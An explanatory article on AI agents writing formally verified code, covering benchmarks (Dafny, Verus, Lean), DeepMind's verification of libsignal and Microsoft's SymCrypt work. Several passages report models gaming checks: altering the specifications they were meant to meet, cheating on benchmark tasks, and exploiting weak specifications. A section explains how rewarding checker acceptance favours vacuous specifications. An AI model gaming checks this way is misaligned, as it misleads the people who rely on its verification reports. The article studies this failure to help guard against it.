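The tasks are mostly small, with typical solutions under 100 lines. Models wrote plausible code easily and failed mainly on the proofs. The length of a specification was a poor predictor of success, but longer solutions failed more often. The researchers inspected a sample of successful answers by hand and judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent badly translated from another language. In those cases the model had solved a valid task that differed from the intended one.

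Zhao and colleagues argue that easy tasks inflate such scores. Their benchmark consists of 77 textbook algorithms, including ones for sorting and for finding routes through networks. Many are difficult to verify because their correctness depends on a property of a whole data structure. A red-black tree, for example, stores items in order and uses coloured nodes to keep its branches at similar lengths. Proving that one rearrangement of a few nodes preserves the order is fairly easy, but to verify that a new item is inserted correctly, the model must also prove that all paths down the tree still have equal numbers of black nodes.

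Each task has the same specification in all three languages, so the scores show the effect of the language more clearly than those of the earlier benchmark. With up to 15 rounds of repair, Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7 per cent in Verus and 7.8 per cent in Lean. With up to eight rounds, GPT-5.3 Codex solved 42.9 per cent in Dafny and 11.7 per cent in both Verus and Lean.

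Gemini's errors help to explain the differences. In Dafny, it fixed its grammatical mistakes within a few rounds and could then concentrate on the logic. Verus code has to obey Rust's strict rules as well as Verus's own, and Gemini was still making basic mistakes in the last rounds. Dafny also lets programmers use whole numbers of unlimited size, whereas a Verus program uses the fixed-size numbers of a real machine, so the proof has to rule out overflow. In Lean, Gemini often cited lemmas that do not exist. (A lemma is a small theorem that other proofs can use.)

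These scores count a program only if a second AI model classifies it as using the requested algorithm. Without that condition, Gemini's score in Dafny would be 55.8 per cent instead of 40.3. Some of the rejected programs relied on cheating, but others were correct and used a simpler algorithm. The lower figure therefore slightly understates Gemini's usefulness to someone who wants correct answers and doesn't mind waiting longer for them.

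### Starting from a description

In both of these benchmarks, the model gets a finished formal specification. Most programmers start with a description in ordinary language, and somebody has to turn it into a specification first. VeriContest tests this step as well. It has 1,006 problems from LeetCode and Codeforces, two websites for programming exercises and contests, and uses Rust with Verus. The researchers supply a description, a specification, code and a proof for every problem, which lets them test each part of the work separately. GPT-5.5 scored as follows with a single attempt at each task:

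| Given to the model | Model must write | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Code | 97.51% |
| Description | Specification | 57.16% |
| Specification and code | Proof | 13.82% |
| Description | Specification, code and proof | 6.76% |

If GPT-5.5's success at each of the three parts were independent of the others, it would complete all three 7.7 per cent of the time (0.5716 × 0.9751 × 0.1382), which is close to the last figure.

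To grade a specification, Xie and colleagues compare its preconditions with their own. Where possible, they also turn its postconditions into a program and run it on correct and incorrect answers. The specification must accept every correct answer and reject every incorrect one, and a typical problem has about 2,600 incorrect answers. This catches failures that a proof checker cannot. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct search program but specified only that the result should contain two numbers, and Verus accepted the proof. Syntax errors accounted for 72 per cent of GPT-5.5's failures at this stage, so its 57 per cent result reflects unfamiliarity with Verus as well as difficulty in working out what the problem requires.

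The models also wrote worse code when given a formal specification instead of a description in ordinary language, with GPT-5.5's score falling from 97.5 to 77.4 per cent. A common mistake was using number types that Verus allows in proofs but not in executable code. Models also translated conditions such as "for every pair of elements" directly into loops, which made some programs too slow. A likely reason is that their training data contains many programming problems in ordinary language but very few formal specifications.

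Problem difficulty affects proof writing more than coding. On the easiest Codeforces problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code 98 per cent of the time and a valid proof 30 per cent of the time. On the hardest, its code was always correct, but it wrote a valid proof only 3.7 per cent of the time. The median problem has 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof, and the longest proof has 1,769 lines.

A low success rate at writing proofs is less worrying than a low success rate at writing code would be, because the proof checker rejects every failed proof. Users of unverified code may not find out which 2.5 per cent of programs are wrong until one causes trouble.

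### Whole repositories

In a repository, the full collection of a software project's files, a proof about one function often depends on lemmas about functions in other files, and a change to the code can break proofs throughout the project. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can handle both problems in *Vero*. They built 43 Lean projects with a total of 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. They based 30 of the projects on Python software and 13 on projects that people had already verified in other languages.

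One specification, from a simple bank ledger, requires that if an account does not exist yet, creating it gives it a balance of zero. Even this small claim involves three functions, which check whether an account exists, create it and look up its balance. The agents could edit files and run Lean for up to 90 minutes per project. A project counted as solved only if they proved every specification in it.

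GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, solved 27 of the 43 projects when it had to write both code and proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight and Claude Sonnet 5 solved two. When given the code and asked only for proofs, GPT-5.5 solved 25, Opus 4.8 solved ten and Sonnet 5 solved two. Ten projects remained unsolved in both versions.

GPT-5.5 proved 87 per cent of the individual specifications, so it usually made substantial progress even in projects it did not finish. But nine of its 16 unfinished projects had more than ten specifications left, and the specifications it failed to prove tended to depend on the same few missing invariants. The hardest claims for the agents were that an output accounts for every relevant input, and they failed to prove 47 per cent of these.

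In the projects that agents completed, lemmas they had written themselves typically made up more than 70 per cent of the proof text. In 80 of 82 completed runs, at least one lemma supported two or more specifications. Specifications that needed long chains of lemmas tended to be harder to prove. Ye and colleagues checked how other runs had done on the specifications in GPT-5.5's finished proofs. When the agents also wrote the code, those runs proved 84 per cent of the specifications that needed no lemmas, but only 51 per cent of those that needed a chain of four or more.

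An agent that writes its own code can choose an algorithm that is easy to verify. In five cases, agents replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one and proved all 250 specifications involved, up from 201 with the original code. But agents usually settled on their code early and spent the remaining time on proofs, even when changing the code might have helped.

Specifications can also contain mistakes, and no agent can satisfy an impossible one. In Vero, a specification S is a claim about any implementation x, so an agent may respond with a proof that none exists:

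¬∃x S(x)

An agent can also prove that several specifications conflict, even if each can be met by itself. For example, no program can give an empty ledger a total of 0 and every ledger a total of at least 1. While the benchmark was being built, such proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. They cannot expose a specification that is too weak, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy.

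Some researchers try to make long proofs manageable by building agents that divide the work. Tan's agent for Lean splits a theorem into smaller goals, tries to prove each one and splits it again if necessary. It can look up existing lemmas, and a separate component stops approaches that aren't making progress. On a pilot set of tasks, the same underlying model succeeded 46 per cent of the time with ordinary repair and 69 per cent with the full system. On a larger set, a version of the system solved seven of 42 previously unsolved tasks.

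Tan also built a repository-scale test based on an existing effort to verify curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that Signal uses. The test has 190 main theorems and 4,933 supporting lemmas, with up to 179 lemmas for a single theorem. Although the test specifies which lemmas the agent should prove, Tan describes the early results as weak.

### Why the scores differ so much

The best scores range from 7 to 68 per cent, mainly because the benchmarks set different tasks and allow different amounts of effort. The table gives the best result by a single model in one run.

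| Benchmark | Given to the model | Effort allowed | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues | Specification | 5 attempts on most tasks | Dafny 67.5%, Verus 30.9%, Lean 17.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Specification and description | Up to 15 rounds of repair | Dafny 42.9%, Verus 24.7%, Lean 11.7% |
| Xie and colleagues, proof only | Specification and code | 1 attempt | Verus 13.8% |
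| Xie and colleagues, whole task | Description | 1 attempt | Verus 6.8% |
| Ye and colleagues | Specifications for a whole project | 90 minutes with tools | Lean 27 of 43 projects (63%) |

GPT-5.5 finished most of the Lean projects in Vero but proved only 14 per cent of the single functions in VeriContest. Differences in effort probably explain much of the gap. In VeriContest, the model had one attempt and could not run the verifier, while in Vero it could run Lean any number of times within an hour and a half. At its default effort setting, it solved only two Vero projects instead of 27. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 were often still writing proofs when their time ran out, so a longer limit might also have raised their scores.

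Xie and colleagues' construction of VeriContest also indicates what more effort can achieve. They gave proof templates and worked examples to a coding agent based on an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex. If the agent failed for 20 minutes, an expert gave it advice or finished the proof. The team verified 1,006 of the 1,360 problems it attempted and discarded the other 354 after a further 20 minutes. The benchmark leaves out those 354 problems and many that Verus could not handle, so a random sample of contest problems would be harder.

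AI companies' own results are particularly hard to compare. Harmonic, which develops theorem-proving AI, claimed in an announcement cited by Zhao and colleagues that its system Aristotle had achieved 96.8 per cent on proof generation in Verina, a Lean benchmark. In tests by Bursuc and colleagues, the best general-purpose model solved 15.3 per cent of tasks drawn from Verina, but the models had only five attempts and had to write the code as well as the proof. Harmonic also reported errors in 10 per cent of Verina's specifications, which makes a score close to 100 per cent harder to interpret.

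Models are improving quickly. On DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs, the best model solved 68 per cent in June 2024 and 89 per cent a little over a year later, when Bursuc and colleagues reran the test with the original prompts. DafnyBench is easier than newer tests such as VeriContest and Vero, however, because it supplies the program and its specification, and the model only has to add the missing invariants and other hints. GPT-5.5, the strongest model overall in both of those newer tests, dates from April 2026, and later models may do better.

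## Which real software has been proved correct, and at what cost?

Nobody relies on the programs in those benchmarks, but researchers have also proved properties of software that millions of people use. Until recently, they wrote most of those proofs themselves. Three of the older projects, an operating-system kernel, a compiler and a collection of cryptographic code, give an idea of how much work a proof used to take and what benefits it brought.

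### Proofs written by people

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has complete control of the hardware. It shares out memory, decides which program runs next and passes messages between programs, so a bug in it can defeat every protection in the software above it. In 2009 a team in Sydney led by Gerwin Klein finished proving, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what an abstract specification permits.

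Klein's team used a method called refinement. One description of a system refines another if the second permits everything the first can do. For instance, the abstract specification of seL4 lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run. A more detailed description that always picks the ready program with the highest priority refines that specification. The team proved that a detailed model of the kernel refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the detailed model, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

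The proof came to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and nine into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken just over two. (Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives the figure as twenty years, but several people worked in parallel.)

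Testing and early use had exposed 16 bugs in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. The proof still assumed that the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code and the processor were correct. The team later extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors.

A project for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave professional hackers control of one compartment of the software on an unmanned helicopter that ran seL4. They could not reach the rest of the system from there. This is limited evidence, since the test involved only one team and one aircraft, but the hackers started with more access than most real attackers would have.

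A proof about C code is of limited use if the compiler turns the code into something else. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France built CompCert, a C compiler with a proof in Rocq that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. The theorem covers source programs that are free of "undefined behaviour", meaning actions such as reading past the end of an array, for which the C standard sets no result. If CompCert produces machine code from such a program, then

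possible behaviours of the machine code ⊆ possible behaviours of the source program

The compiled program need not have every behavior its C source allows, because C sometimes leaves a choice to the compiler, such as whether f() or g() runs first in f() + g(). CompCert works in a series of passes, each making a limited change to the program. Leroy's team proved each pass correct and then combined the proofs. The whole development is roughly 100,000 lines of Rocq, including most of the compiler, and took about six person-years.

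The best evidence that the proof helped comes from researchers who had no part in it. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011) wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs without undefined behaviour. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. If the same program prints different checksums when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs and found bugs in every compiler they tested.

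Testing also found bugs in CompCert, but in parts that the proof did not cover. In one case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal model of the processor did not limit the number's size. After Leroy's team fixed these problems, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no case in which the development version of CompCert produced wrong code. No other compiler tested achieved this. CompCert attempts fewer optimisations than its big rivals, which leaves fewer opportunities for bugs, so the proof may not be the only reason for this result. But the other compilers had bugs in the same stages that CompCert's proof covers.

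Project Everest, which began in 2016, set out to verify the software behind secure web connections. Its researchers, at Microsoft, Inria in France, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, used F\*, a language in which programmers write code and proofs together. They also created several smaller languages, including Vale, for verifying fast assembly code.

The project's best-known product is HACL\*, a library of cryptographic algorithms. The first version had about 23,000 lines of F\*, which a tool translated into about 7,000 lines of C. The proofs show that each algorithm computes the right result and makes no memory errors. They also show that the code never uses a secret to choose a branch or a memory address, which rules out timing leaks like the one in the simple RSA program. Firefox and the Linux kernel both use code from HACL\*.

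*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes what held such libraries back. Two of its authors, Cédric Fournet and Jonathan Protzenko, had worked on Everest. Engineers disliked tool-generated code because they worried that they could never maintain or extend it. Verifying code was also orders of magnitude harder than writing it, and every change to the code could require repairing the proofs again.

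### How AlphaProof Code verified part of Signal

AI agents could take over much of that work. In Google DeepMind's most ambitious attempt so far, *AlphaProof Code*, published on 10 November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used a group of AI agents to prove security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app.

Two phones that communicate through Signal begin with a handshake called PQXDH, in which they agree on a secret. The handshake combines elliptic-curve cryptography with a post-quantum scheme. After that, a mechanism called the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys. In its simplest form, a ratchet computes each key from the one before with a one-way function H:

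k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), k₄ = H(k₃), …

The phones delete each key after use. A thief who steals k₃ cannot work backwards to k₁ or k₂, so earlier messages stay secret, which is called forward secrecy. But the thief can compute k₄ and every key after it. The phones therefore periodically exchange fresh random values and mix the resulting secrets into the chain. A thief who no longer has access to either phone cannot compute the new keys, a form of recovery called post-compromise security.

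The verification had four parts:

1. People worked with an AI agent to write specifications of Signal's security goals in Lean, and human experts reviewed every one.
2. The team produced a formal model of AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors, which are in almost all phones.
3. Prover agents, which worked without supervision, wrote the proofs.
4. A gatekeeper accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification.

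The gatekeeper closes off a trick that models have used in benchmarks, where they sometimes altered the specification they were supposed to meet.

The model of AArch64 defines what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. For example, "add x0, x1, x2" stores (x1 + x2) mod 2⁶⁴ in x0. According to Tom's Hardware, the model also covers system calls and the way Linux runs a program. A proof at this level is about the compiler's output, so nobody has to trust the Rust compiler.

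The disadvantage is that machine code has lost most of the structure that helps people reason about a program, such as variable names, types and the boundaries between pieces of data, so the agents had to reconstruct it in the proofs. They wrote roughly 6.5 million lines of Lean. Tom's Hardware attributes 5.3 million of these to matching the binary's instructions with their formal description and 1.2 million to reasoning about the protocol.

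The kernel checks the proofs, so people need to read only the specifications and the model of the processor, which come to about 26,000 lines. Schneier (2026) welcomed the project in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, where a commenter, Clive Robinson, asked who was going to read six million lines. Robinson estimates that a paperback has about 10,000 lines. At that length, the proofs would fill 650 paperbacks and the trusted part fewer than three, though it is much harder to read than a paperback.

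DeepMind's agents also picked out about 1 per cent of the codebase for people to look at again. The number of lines is a poor guide to the difficulty of a proof, since an agent can write a longer proof than it needs to. DeepMind's own figures also differ, as the summary of its announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", about half the number in the paper.

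### What the Signal proof covers

Chaudhuri and colleagues linked libsignal with a small command-line program and verified the resulting binary, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). They did not verify the Signal app or all of libsignal. The proofs cover setting up sessions between two people and exchanging messages in them, but not key generation. If a phone's random number generator produced predictable keys, an eavesdropper could read the messages even though every theorem was true.

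The proofs also assume that basic cryptographic operations, such as encryption and hashing, work as intended. Libnanews' *Signal* (2026) reports that contracts and assumptions stand in for these components. A contract here is a list of preconditions and postconditions, like those of the Dafny function Largest. The theorems apply to a real phone only if the code for these operations fulfils its contracts and the underlying mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think. So the conclusion in Tom's Hardware that "Signal is safe" is stronger than what the theorems prove.

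The result does not cover WhatsApp, although several news reports presented it as a validation of WhatsApp too. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol but has its own modified copy of libsignal, and a proof about one binary does not carry over to another, however similar their protocols are. Said and Morio (2026) compared the behaviour of the two libraries in *From Specs to Apps* and found undocumented differences.

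DeepMind used two styles of proof from the study of cryptographic protocols. In a symbolic proof, messages are expressions instead of strings of bits, and the attacker can combine them only according to fixed rules. Suppose a phone sends enc(m, H(s)), which stands for the message m encrypted under the hash of a secret s. The attacker sees everything on the network and has these rules:

- From enc(m, k) and k, the attacker can obtain m.
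- From x, the attacker can compute H(x), but not the other way round.

The attacker needs H(s) to read m, and can get it only from s. The message is safe if the phones never send s, but if a bug makes one of them send s unencrypted, the attacker can read the message by applying each rule once. A symbolic proof shows that no sequence of permitted steps, in any run of the protocol, leads to the secret.

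Symbolic proofs treat encryption as perfect, so they can miss real attacks. For example, some ciphers let an attacker flip a bit of the message by flipping a bit of the encrypted text, and none of the rules above describes that step.

Computational proofs are more realistic. They treat messages as strings of bits and use adversary models like the guessing game for encryption. The usual argument is a reduction, which turns any successful attack on the protocol into an attack on one of its components. It leads to a bound of roughly this form:

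Pr[attack on the protocol succeeds] ≤ sum of Pr[attack on a component succeeds], over every use of every component

Suppose, for example, that a conversation contains a million encrypted messages (about 2²⁰) and an attacker can break the encryption of each with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The bound for the whole conversation is then about 2⁻⁸⁰. A better attack on the encryption scheme would raise this bound and so weaken the guarantee, but the theorem would still be true.

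According to EconoTimes, the computational proofs cover the confidentiality and authenticity of messages, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, all against attackers with ordinary computers. A separate symbolic proof covers attackers with a future quantum computer, but only for the secrecy of the handshake. Said and Morio note that PQXDH still relies on older cryptography to establish who is at the other end. PQXDH therefore protects traffic recorded now from being decrypted by a future quantum computer, but it was not designed to stop someone who already has such a computer from impersonating a user.

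Post-compromise security has a similar limit. A Signal conversation can consist of several sessions, and the software that creates and selects them does not always preserve the property. Said and Morio reproduced a known counterexample in which a whole conversation fails to recover from a compromise. This does not contradict DeepMind's theorems, which are about sessions, but a user who hears that Signal has "post-compromise security" probably assumes that it applies to the whole conversation.

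### Restored bugs and outside checks

To test whether their theorems would fail for faulty code, the team put two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long ago back into separate copies of the software. In each case, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty program violated one of the symbolic security theorems, which is much stronger evidence of a flaw than failing to find a proof that the theorem holds.

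The test is good evidence that the specifications rule out some bugs, because buggy code would satisfy an empty specification as easily as correct code would. But the test used only two bugs, both already known, so it cannot show how many kinds of mistake the specifications miss. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the current version of Signal, so the project's immediate benefit was greater confidence in code that was already in good shape.

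DeepMind researchers said this was the first time anyone had formally verified the implementation of such a widely deployed protocol, with or without AI, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The paper makes the narrower claim that the proofs are the first to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The word "unmodified" matters because researchers connected with Everest had already proved security properties of miTLS, an implementation of the protocol behind secure websites, but they wrote miTLS in order to verify it.

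The paper has nine authors, and if all of them had worked on nothing else for the four weeks, that would amount to 36 person-weeks, or less than a year of one person's time. That estimate leaves out any other staff and the cost of training the Gemini models behind the agents. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the company did not disclose what the project cost, and that Signal's earlier work verifying parts of its code helped speed it up.

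DeepMind has released the specifications and proofs, so outsiders can read the 26,000 lines and check them with the Lean kernel. Repeating the agents' work would be harder. The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* reports that it is unclear whether Google will offer the system as a product. It also quotes Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the project's leaders, who sees "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software.

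### Verifying code as engineers write it

SymCrypt is the cryptographic library in Windows and in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft is gradually rewriting it in Rust. The company's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that Rust excludes broad classes of memory errors, and that proofs in Lean then establish that the code computes what the published standard requires.

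Ho and colleagues illustrate the method with a function from ML-KEM, the post-quantum scheme. Arithmetic in ML-KEM wraps around at 3,329, so the software constantly has to bring numbers back below that limit. The function does this for any x below 6,658. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

```
const Q: u64 = 3329;
const R: u64 = 1_290_168;   // 2^32 / Q, rounded up

fn reduce(x: &mut u64) {
    let n = (*x * R) >> 32;
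    *x = *x - n * Q;
}
```

Division is slow, so the function multiplies by R and then drops the last 32 bits, which is the same as dividing by 2³² and rounding down. The result n is 0 if x is below 3,329 and 1 otherwise. The second line then subtracts either nothing or 3,329.

R has to be exactly right. Suppose the programmer had rounded 2³²/3,329 down to 1,290,167 instead of up. For x = 3,329, the product would be 4,294,965,943, which is 1,353 short of 2³², so n would be 0 instead of 1. The function would then return 3,329 instead of 0. It would still be right for the other 6,657 permitted inputs, so a thousand random tests would miss the bug about 86 per cent of the time. Testing every input to this function would catch the bug, but the encryption program that calls it has too many possible inputs to test them all.

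A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. The Rust function changes x in place, while the Lean version returns a new value, which is much easier to reason about. The translation works because Rust's rules guarantee that no other part of the program can read or change x while the function runs. The proof for this function must show that no number grows too large for its 64 bits or falls below zero, and that the result equals x mod 3,329. With Lean's automation, it takes a couple of lines. For harder functions, AI agents write the proofs.

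The whole development has 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, a ratio of about 14 to 1. It covers code that Microsoft has deployed, such as its implementations of ML-KEM and the hash function SHA-3, and experimental code that Ho and colleagues do not consider ready for use. They found minor flaws in the deployed code while verifying it. The verified Rust is generally faster than the C versions.

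People still write or review the specifications. Ho and colleagues copied the standards into Lean line by line where they could, so that a reviewer can compare the two, and they ran the Lean versions on official test data. They also proved mathematical facts that are stated without proof in the standards. For instance, ML-KEM occasionally fails to decrypt a message correctly, and the team proved that this happens no more often than stated in its specification.

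Unlike DeepMind, the SymCrypt team trusts the Rust compiler, as well as Aeneas and a companion tool that prepares code for Aeneas. The team also relies on hand-written descriptions of some special processor instructions. The proofs do not cover timing leaks, which Microsoft looks for with other tools. Aeneas cannot handle programs that do several things at once and offers little support for code marked "unsafe", in which the programmer switches off some of Rust's protections.

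This work now takes much less time. At the start of the project, verifying ML-KEM's fast method of multiplying polynomials, just one component of the algorithm, took about six months. Ho and colleagues now need about a week of an agent's time and a few days of human review to specify, write and verify another whole algorithm. They put the cost at a few dollars per line of Rust. If that held for all 16,700 lines, the total would be tens of thousands of dollars.

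In a talk published by Lean (2026), Son Ho is quoted as claiming, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." But the paper does not measure the gain in productivity, because the tools and agents changed so much during the project and the team became more experienced.

Apple has published its implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA together with proofs that they follow the official standards. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) used agents to prove in Rocq that parts of liblzma, a widely used C library for unpacking compressed files, are free of memory errors. The proofs use CompCert's formal definition of C. The agents ran 1,595 sessions on a single decoding function, while people controlled the specifications. The work also exposed an instance of undefined behaviour.

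That library became famous in 2024, when someone planted a back door in it. The attacker hid the malicious code in test files and had the build process insert it, so a proof about the decoder's source code would not have revealed the back door.

### Other work on Signal, and Move's borrow checker

Signal Shot, a project announced in April 2026 to verify Signal in Lean, is closer to Microsoft's approach than to DeepMind's. Participants intend to translate Signal's Rust code with Aeneas and prove the translation correct. Bhargavan (2026), in *Software Verification in Lean*, describes it as a challenge to the research community, launched at a workshop in Paris. Slides by Tegmark (2026) show how the organisers divide up the related work on curve25519-dalek, a library Signal uses. Volunteers choose tasks from a shared list, and a public map shows how the library's functions depend on each other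 and which are verified.

The Beneficial AI Foundation pays for Signal Shot, according to Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof*. Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, warns that parts of Signal's software contain a lot of unsafe Rust and will need additional tools.

Signal Shot is still useful despite DeepMind's result. A proof about a binary holds only for that binary. A new compiler version can change instructions throughout a program even when its source code hasn't changed, and someone then has to repair the proof. A proof about source code needs repairs only where the source changes, but its users have to trust the compiler.

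An alternative that takes less work is to monitor the software while it runs. Said and Morio adapted WhatsApp Web and Signal's desktop app to give a monitor access to their network messages and cryptographic operations. The monitor checks each step against a formal model and raises an alarm if the step does not fit the model. A separate tool proves security properties of the model. The work on WhatsApp took three person-weeks, even though WhatsApp's code is not public. Because the monitor checks only the runs it observes, it cannot detect bugs that those runs do not trigger.

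The other project with published figures for time saved verified the "borrow checker" of Move, a programming language for blockchain software that handles digital money. The borrow checker rejects programs in which a reference could outlive the data it points to, or in which one part could change data while another part is relying on it. Lean reports that the verification took 39,000 lines and 27 working days with the help of AI, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. That would be about four to five times as fast, but nobody did the work without AI, so the comparison depends on how accurate the estimate is.

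### Comparing the costs

| Project | What the proof establishes | Size | Time and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | C code does only what the kernel's specification permits | 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 of proof | About 20 person-years, including 9 on tools |
| CompCert | Machine code does only what the C source permits | About 100,000 lines, including most of the compiler | About 6 person-years |
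| HACL\* (Project Everest) | Algorithms are correct, without memory errors or secret-dependent branches | 7,000 lines of C from 23,000 of F\* | Part of a project that lasted several years |
| AlphaProof Code | A binary containing libsignal has certain security properties | 6.5 million lines of proof, 26,000 trusted | 4 weeks, cost undisclosed |
| SymCrypt | Rust code follows cryptographic standards and does not crash | 16,700 lines of Rust, 237,000 of Lean | At first 6 months for one component, now about a week of agent time and a few days of review per algorithm; a few dollars per line |
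| Move's borrow checker | The checks on references are sound | 39,000 lines | 27 working days |

Dividing seL4's 20 person-years by AlphaProof Code's four weeks would not give the speed-up from AI. Person-years measure labour, while the four weeks are calendar time for a team with a large and undisclosed amount of computing power. The seL4 figure also includes developing tools, whereas the newer projects could start with Lean's large library of mathematics, which volunteers had spent years building.

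The tasks also differed. An operating-system kernel has to keep its data structures consistent through every possible sequence of requests, and many of its functions can affect the same data. Most cryptographic functions take an input and return an output, and a detailed public standard already describes the correct output. Some proofs took little work even without the latest agents. Amazon needed 18 person-days to prove that one component of Cedar, its system for deciding who may access what, works as intended.

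The comparisons within a single project are more informative, though neither is a controlled experiment. SymCrypt went from six months for one component to less than two weeks for a whole algorithm, and the estimated saving for Move is smaller but still considerable. For SymCrypt, the remaining human work is a few days of reviewing the specification and the main theorems.

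## Does the specification say what people need?

People still spend days reviewing specifications because a proof checker can only check whether code meets its specification, which is all that "correct" means in a proof. Users of a verified program no longer need to worry whether the code handles some unusual input properly, but they do need to know whether the specification rules out everything they would object to.

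### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants to sort a list of whole numbers and specifies that the output must be in order:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this program, which ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so the postcondition is true.

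The obvious repairs don't quite work. If the output must also have the same length as the input, the program can return a list of zeros. If it must also contain the same values, then for the input 3, 1, 3 the program can return 1, 1, 3. That list is in order, has three elements and contains the values 1 and 3, but it is still wrong. The programmer needs this clause:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
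```

A multiset records how many times each value occurs and ignores the order, so the clause requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. For whole numbers, the two clauses together allow exactly one output for each input. If the program sorted customer records by surname instead, two customers called Lee could appear in either order.

Both clauses concern only the list the program returns, so neither limits the running time. Insertion sort, a simple method, makes about n²/4 comparisons on average to sort n elements. For a million elements, that is 2.5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, which take about four minutes at a billion a second. A more efficient method makes about 2 × 10⁷ comparisons, which take a fiftieth of a second. The clauses don't prevent leaks either. Insertion sort runs faster on a list that is already nearly in order, so someone who times it learns something about the contents.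 A program that printed the whole list on a public screen would still meet the specification.

### Four kinds of fault

The specification that accepts an empty list is *too weak*, because it permits wrong answers.

A *contradictory* specification sets conditions that nothing can meet. For example, a function's precondition might require a list of 300 different one-byte values, which cannot exist because a byte has only 256 possible values. The proof has to cover only inputs that meet the precondition, so once the author has proved that there are none, Dafny will accept any code. A verified caller could never establish the precondition, but unverified code could still call the function. Contradictory postconditions are less dangerous when the precondition allows some input, because no program that finishes can satisfy them, and the programmer soon notices that every attempt fails.

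A specification can also be *true but irrelevant*. Many computers compare text by the letters' numeric codes, which put all capitals before small letters. A sorting program proved correct for that order would put "Zoe" before "adam", which is no use for an address book. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an article by two employees of Runtime Verification, describes a more serious case. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Etcd uses an algorithm called Raft, and Claude returned essentially the description of Raft from the original research paper. The model passed every check, but proving a theorem about it would have shown little about Etcd's own code.

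The full sorting specification determines the output completely, so it is not too weak in the earlier sense, but it omits hazards related to running time and leaks. Such omissions are hard to find because nothing in the text looks wrong. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson's software-testing company, Antithesis, spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further flaws in the verified code.

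### Why rewards favour weak and contradictory specifications

Weak and contradictory specifications make proofs easier. The other two faults generally don't. For example, proving that a program sorts by the wrong alphabet takes about as much work as proving that it sorts by the right one. An AI system that earns a reward whenever the checker accepts its proof will therefore tend to drift towards weak or contradictory specifications.

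Suppose a model writes both the specification and the proof. In 95 of 100 attempts it writes a faithful specification, and it proves a tenth of those. In the other five it writes a vacuous one, which useless code can satisfy, and proves it every time. On average, the checker accepts 9.5 faithful attempts and five vacuous ones, so vacuous specifications make up 5 per cent of the attempts but 34 per cent of the rewarded ones. Training on those rewards then makes vacuous specifications more common, even if the model has no intention to cheat. A loop that retries until something passes also favours them, even without training. If people write the specification, a model can still learn to exploit weaknesses they left in it, as Tan's model did when it learned to answer 0 to the problem about cowbells.

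Tolmach and Klaus reproduce an example of a contradiction from Cornish and colleagues, who gave a deliberately false claim to a model that translates mathematics into Lean. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model's translation declared x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. The mistranslation may have been an ordinary mistake, but a system that rewarded valid proofs would still have rewarded it.

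Some models behave better than this argument suggests. The cryptography company Succinct reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that it never caught Claude taking shortcuts. When a mistake in a definition made a theorem weaker than the one in the research paper Succinct was working from, Claude proved the stronger version, even though the weaker one would have been easier. This is one company's experience with one model, and the company may have missed some shortcuts.

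### How often "verified" means little

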